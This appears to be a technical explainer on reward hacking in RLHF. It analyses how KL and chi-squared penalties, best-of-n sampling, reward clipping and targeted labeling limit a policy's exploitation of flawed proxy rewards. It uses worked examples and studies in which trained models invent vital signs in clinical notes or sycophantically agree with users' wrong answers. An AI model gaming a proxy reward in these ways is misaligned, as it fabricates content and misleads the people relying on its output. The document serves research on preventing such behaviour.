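Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, comes close to the limit. To find its KL divergence, suppose that no two responses have the same reward and that each is individually very unlikely. Rank the responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank u of an ordinary response is uniform on this scale, while the rank of the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so the KL is the average of its logarithm:

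log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n. At n = 16, the KL is 1.84 nats. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a limit of 1.92 at that KL.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which many papers had used as the exact KL, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, where a model has two equally likely outputs with rewards of 0 and 1, the true KL never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate for long free-form text but poor for short answers.

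Best-of-n also limits how much it can amplify a reward hack, because it never makes a response more than n times as probable as under the base model. An exponential tilt, by contrast, can multiply a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β.

### True quality rises, then falls

The best-known measurements of reward hacking come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human labels, the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

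The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖π0), these curves fitted its gain over the initial policy:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and confirmed it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

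Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks and slower declines. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, with variances v_q and v_e. The tilt then raises average quality by v_q/β and average error by v_e/β. Part of the increase in the proxy is only error, but quality keeps rising as β falls. By the covariance rule, quality starts to fall only when its covariance with the proxy, measured under the current tilt, becomes negative. Gao and colleagues suggest that this could happen if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, because the proxy would keep rewarding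 length long after extra length had stopped helping.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward achieved at a given KL, as the projection geometry predicts, but without a measurable gain in gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

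KL was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, because a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. A quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well, so the results don't specifically support the logarithm in the formula.

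### How the limit depends on data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

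σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, is the familiar one, and the second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so a policy can at best choose the best of these, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

The formula implies that the KL budget should be close to log(pM). Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for adjusting the budget than for setting it. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

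To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, then applied either best-of-n or an exponential tilt to them. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any optimization strength.

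These peaks grew in line with √(log M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across proxy sizes, methods and levels of label noise. M and √M fitted much worse. Log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels. The experiments therefore show that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but are weaker evidence for the square root.

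The revision explains how high true reward peaks better than why it then falls. In the theory's best case, the proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing it harder never lowers true reward. Real reward models don't have this guarantee. The experiments also reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, so they would almost never have included a hack that occurs once in a million responses.

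### A hack that costs little

Suppose the base model produces a certain hack with probability 0.001. The proxy gives the hack a reward of 1 and every other response 0, although the hack is no better than the others. Tilting multiplies the odds of the hack by exp(1/β).

| β | Share of hacks | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.51 |
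| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 100% | 6.9 |

The hack goes from rare to common as β falls through a narrow range, and it makes up half of all responses at β = 0.145. The KL divergence from the base model never exceeds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which averages 0.014 nats per token over a 500-token response.

Making the hack rarer in the base model helps only a little. If the base model hacked one time in a million, the tilted policy would still hack 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. Training can reinforce a hack only after sampling it, but a run that samples 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts per update would sample a one-in-a-thousand hack about 16 times in the first update.

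A small KL budget limits reward hacking. If the base model hacks 0.1% of the time, no policy within 0.1 nats of it can hack more than 3.7% of the time. But the budget limits only the total change, and an optimizer can use all of it to increase hacking. At 1.84 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-16 from the base model, an exponential tilt of the base model could hack 36% of the time. Best-of-16 itself would hack at most 1.6% of the time, because it can't raise any response's probability more than 16-fold.

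Hacking is also less likely when the base model often gives good responses. Suppose 30% of its responses are good and get a reward of 0.8, while the hack still gets 1. At β = 0.1, the tilted model now hacks 2.4% of the time, compared with 96% before. The hack's reward is only 0.2 higher, and the base model produces it 300 times less often than good responses, so it remains less likely than they are until β falls below 0.035.

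### Heavy-tailed errors

The rewards in this example are bounded. If errors can be arbitrarily large, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model stays near zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

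Their construction takes the rare responses with rewards above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, while the KL is at most about

(c/t) log(1/P_0(r > t))

where P_0 is the probability under the base model. For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose P_0(r > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, so that the average reward is 1.5. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 to the average and produces a KL divergence from P_0 of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 1,000,000 and a new probability of 0.001%, the gain is again 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P_0(r > x) = e^(−x), adding 15 in the same way would produce a divergence close to 15 nats, however high the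 threshold.

In this situation the exponential tilt doesn't exist, because Z is infinite at every β. The penalized objective therefore has no upper bound. If true quality has light tails, its average can't change much when the KL is near zero, so a policy with a near-zero KL can have an enormous proxy reward and about the same quality as the base model.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow during training, in which case quality might improve too. They consider failure more likely when developers cap the KL at a fixed value, because a policy can then gain more proxy reward from more extreme hacks than from better ordinary responses.

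Their light-tailed result is more encouraging. If errors are independent of quality and both have light enough tails, average quality under the tilt grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper limit. The weight exp((quality + error)/β) is the product of exp(quality/β) and exp(error/β). Because quality and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality, so at a given β the tilt improves quality as much as it would with a perfect proxy. The errors only increase the KL divergence from the base model.

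Independence is a strong assumption, and the weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of quality can't replace it. In an example from the same paper, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with standard deviation 2. Nearly all the highest proxy scores come from these mediocre responses when they have large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality goes to 0 as one selects for ever higher scores. The limit is actually 1, because responses with quality near 1 need smaller errors to reach a given score, but the example still shows that the proxy score can rise without limit while average quality stays bounded.

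They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores were approximately normally distributed for the smaller model on random tokens and for the larger model on text written by Llama 2. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-reward token sequences found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text. Its log probability was about −1,340, so producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

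These results suggest that heavy tails weren't a practical problem in the models tested, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. They also don't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute the declines to dependence between error and quality, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward tend to make responses worse. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards.

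Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by clipping the reward to a fixed range. Clipping can create a new error when extreme outcomes matter, such as large losses in trading. It also wouldn't have prevented the one-in-a-thousand hack, whose reward was never above 1.

### Chi-squared penalties

The KL penalty is weak against rare hacks because it averages the *logarithm* of the probability ratio π/π0. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

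χ²(π‖π0) = ½ (E_π[π/π0] − 1)

As the share of responses that use the hack rises from 13% to 96%, the KL divergence rises from 0.51 to 6.4 nats and the chi-squared divergence from 8.2 to 457.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared is the right measure when a reward model has learned from the base model's responses. Let e(y) be the proxy's error on a response and ε its root-mean-square error over the base model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under a new policy satisfies

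E_π|e| = E_0[(π/π0)|e|] ≤ ε √(1 + 2χ²(π‖π0))

In the hack example, ε is √0.001, or 0.032. At β = 0.2, the inequality limits the average error to 0.132 and the actual error is 0.129, so the chi-squared divergence measures almost exactly how much accuracy the proxy has lost. For best-of-n, Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence implies that the average error is at most εn/√(2n − 1), which is 2.9ε at n = 16.

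If a chi-squared penalty replaces the KL penalty, the optimal policy is

π(y) = π0(y) [1 + (r(y) − E_0[r])/β]

as long as no probability comes out negative. Probability now grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. At β = 0.1, the hack's share is 1.1% instead of 96%, and it reaches half only when β falls to 0.002.

The chi-squared penalty is sometimes less strict than the KL penalty. In the five-output example, where half the base model's outputs are correct, it allows a success rate of 100% at β = 0.5, compared with 88.1% under the KL penalty. It lets a policy shift freely among common responses but limits large increases in rare ones. It limits rare correct solutions just as much as rare hacks, so if the base model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, the fine-tuned policy would solve it only 1.1% of the time at β = 0.1.

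Huang and colleagues apply this idea to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π0) in the DPO loss with π/π0 + log(π/π0), which corresponds to using both penalties. The optimal policy then raises a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. With KL alone, the factor can be as large as exp(R/β).

In their example, a safe response earns a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the base model's output. Two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. There is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, so the learned reward may have their scores swapped. With n = 1,000 and a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05, optimizing this wrong reward gives the worthless response 96% of the probability. A chi-squared penalty of the same strength gives it 0.6% and the safe response the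 rest.

A well-chosen KL penalty also works in this simple case. At β = 0.14, the tilt gives the safe response a probability of about 94% and the worthless one about 3%. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that DPO can fail at every β. They also prove that χPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose typical responses the data cover well. This guarantee assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent χPO's ideal policy.

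### Correcting the proxy first

A stronger penalty leaves the proxy's errors in place. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (October 2026), Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues instead look for the errors that training would exploit and correct them before the final run. Experts label only a small number of responses, so developers must decide which ones to label. They then use the labels to adjust the proxy.

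Their analysis starts from an identity for the regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible value of the penalized objective under the *true* reward. Let π_r be the tilt for the adjusted proxy r, and π_true the tilt for the true reward r_true. Then

regret = β KL(π_r‖π_true) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_t(r_true − r) dt

where Var_t is the variance under the tilt for the mixed reward (1 − t)r + t r_true. The first equality is the earlier result for any policy's shortfall. The second comes from expanding log Z along the path from one reward to the other.

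The identity shows why errors on the base model's typical outputs can be misleading. In the hack example, the variance of the error is 0.001 under the base model. At β = 0.1, the regret is 0.64, and the variance rises to 0.25 at the point on the path between the two tilts where the hack makes up half of the responses. A random sample of base outputs would rarely include the hack, so the proxy would look nearly perfect if it were checked against labels on that sample.

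The labels should therefore cover every response that could become common on this path. Since r_true is unknown, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both it and the adjusted proxy lie within a certain distance of the original proxy. For each response, they find the highest probability any tilt in this range could give it. They then rescale these maximums to sum to 1, which gives the "envelope" distribution. Using it as the labeling distribution minimizes the worst-case ratio between a tilt's probabilities and those of the labeling distribution.

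In practice, developers first train a model on the flawed proxy and sample from it. They then accept or reject each sample with a probability that favors the model's rarer responses. This step matters when the proxy overrates several kinds of bad response by different amounts. The trained model mostly produces the most overrated kind, so labeling its typical outputs could leave the others uncorrected.

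In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The proxy was another language model that scored the notes for completeness. It overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. A stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the "true" quality ratings. The researchers labeled eight notes, had another model rewrite the scoring instructions using the labels, and trained with DPO.

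| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models improved on the original completeness score. The envelope labels prevented the hack, but quality barely improved. The results are averages of three runs, and no physician reviewed the notes.

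A second experiment tested sycophancy where the researchers could calculate the tilt exactly. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user believed. Before tilting, the model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The proxy rewarded agreement with the user, and tilting toward it at β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the base model's answers, the rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. Using 256 envelope labels instead lowered the rate to 2.1%.

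Covering every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model. There were only 116 answers, so labeling all of them directly would have been easier than either method. The experiment isolates the effect of choosing better labels, but it doesn't show how large the saving would be for long responses. The method also depends on the true reward being reasonably close to the proxy, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge developers usually can't verify.

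### When the KL penalty protects

For an exact tilt, there is a simple condition under which a hack stays rare. Suppose a group of hacks has total probability p under the base model, and that the proxy scores each of them at most g above the base model's average reward. Since β log Z is at least that average, the tilt's share of hacks is at most

p exp(g/β)

The share therefore stays below 1% if β is at least g/log(0.01/p).

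| Base probability of the hack | Smallest safe β, g = 1 | Smallest safe β, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.087 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.043 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.022 |

The required β is proportional to the excess reward but falls only logarithmically as the hack becomes rarer. Halving the proxy's largest errors therefore lowers the required β more than making a one-in-ten-thousand hack ten times rarer. If the errors have no upper limit, this condition can't guarantee safety at any β. At β = 0.05, which several of the studies above used, a one-in-a-thousand hack is guaranteed to stay below 1% probability only if its excess reward is under 0.12.

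Developers can estimate p by sampling from the base model if they can recognize the hack. If none of 10,000 responses contains it, p is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, and the smallest safe β for an excess reward of 1 is 0.29. But a β large enough to keep a one-in-a-thousand hack below 1% also keeps an equally rare and equally rewarded correct solution below 1%.

The condition must hold separately for each prompt. A hack with an average probability of 0.001 might occur in 10% of responses to 1% of prompts and never on the rest. On those 1% of prompts, the tilted policy would hack about half the time at β = 0.43, a value that looks safe based on the average probability.
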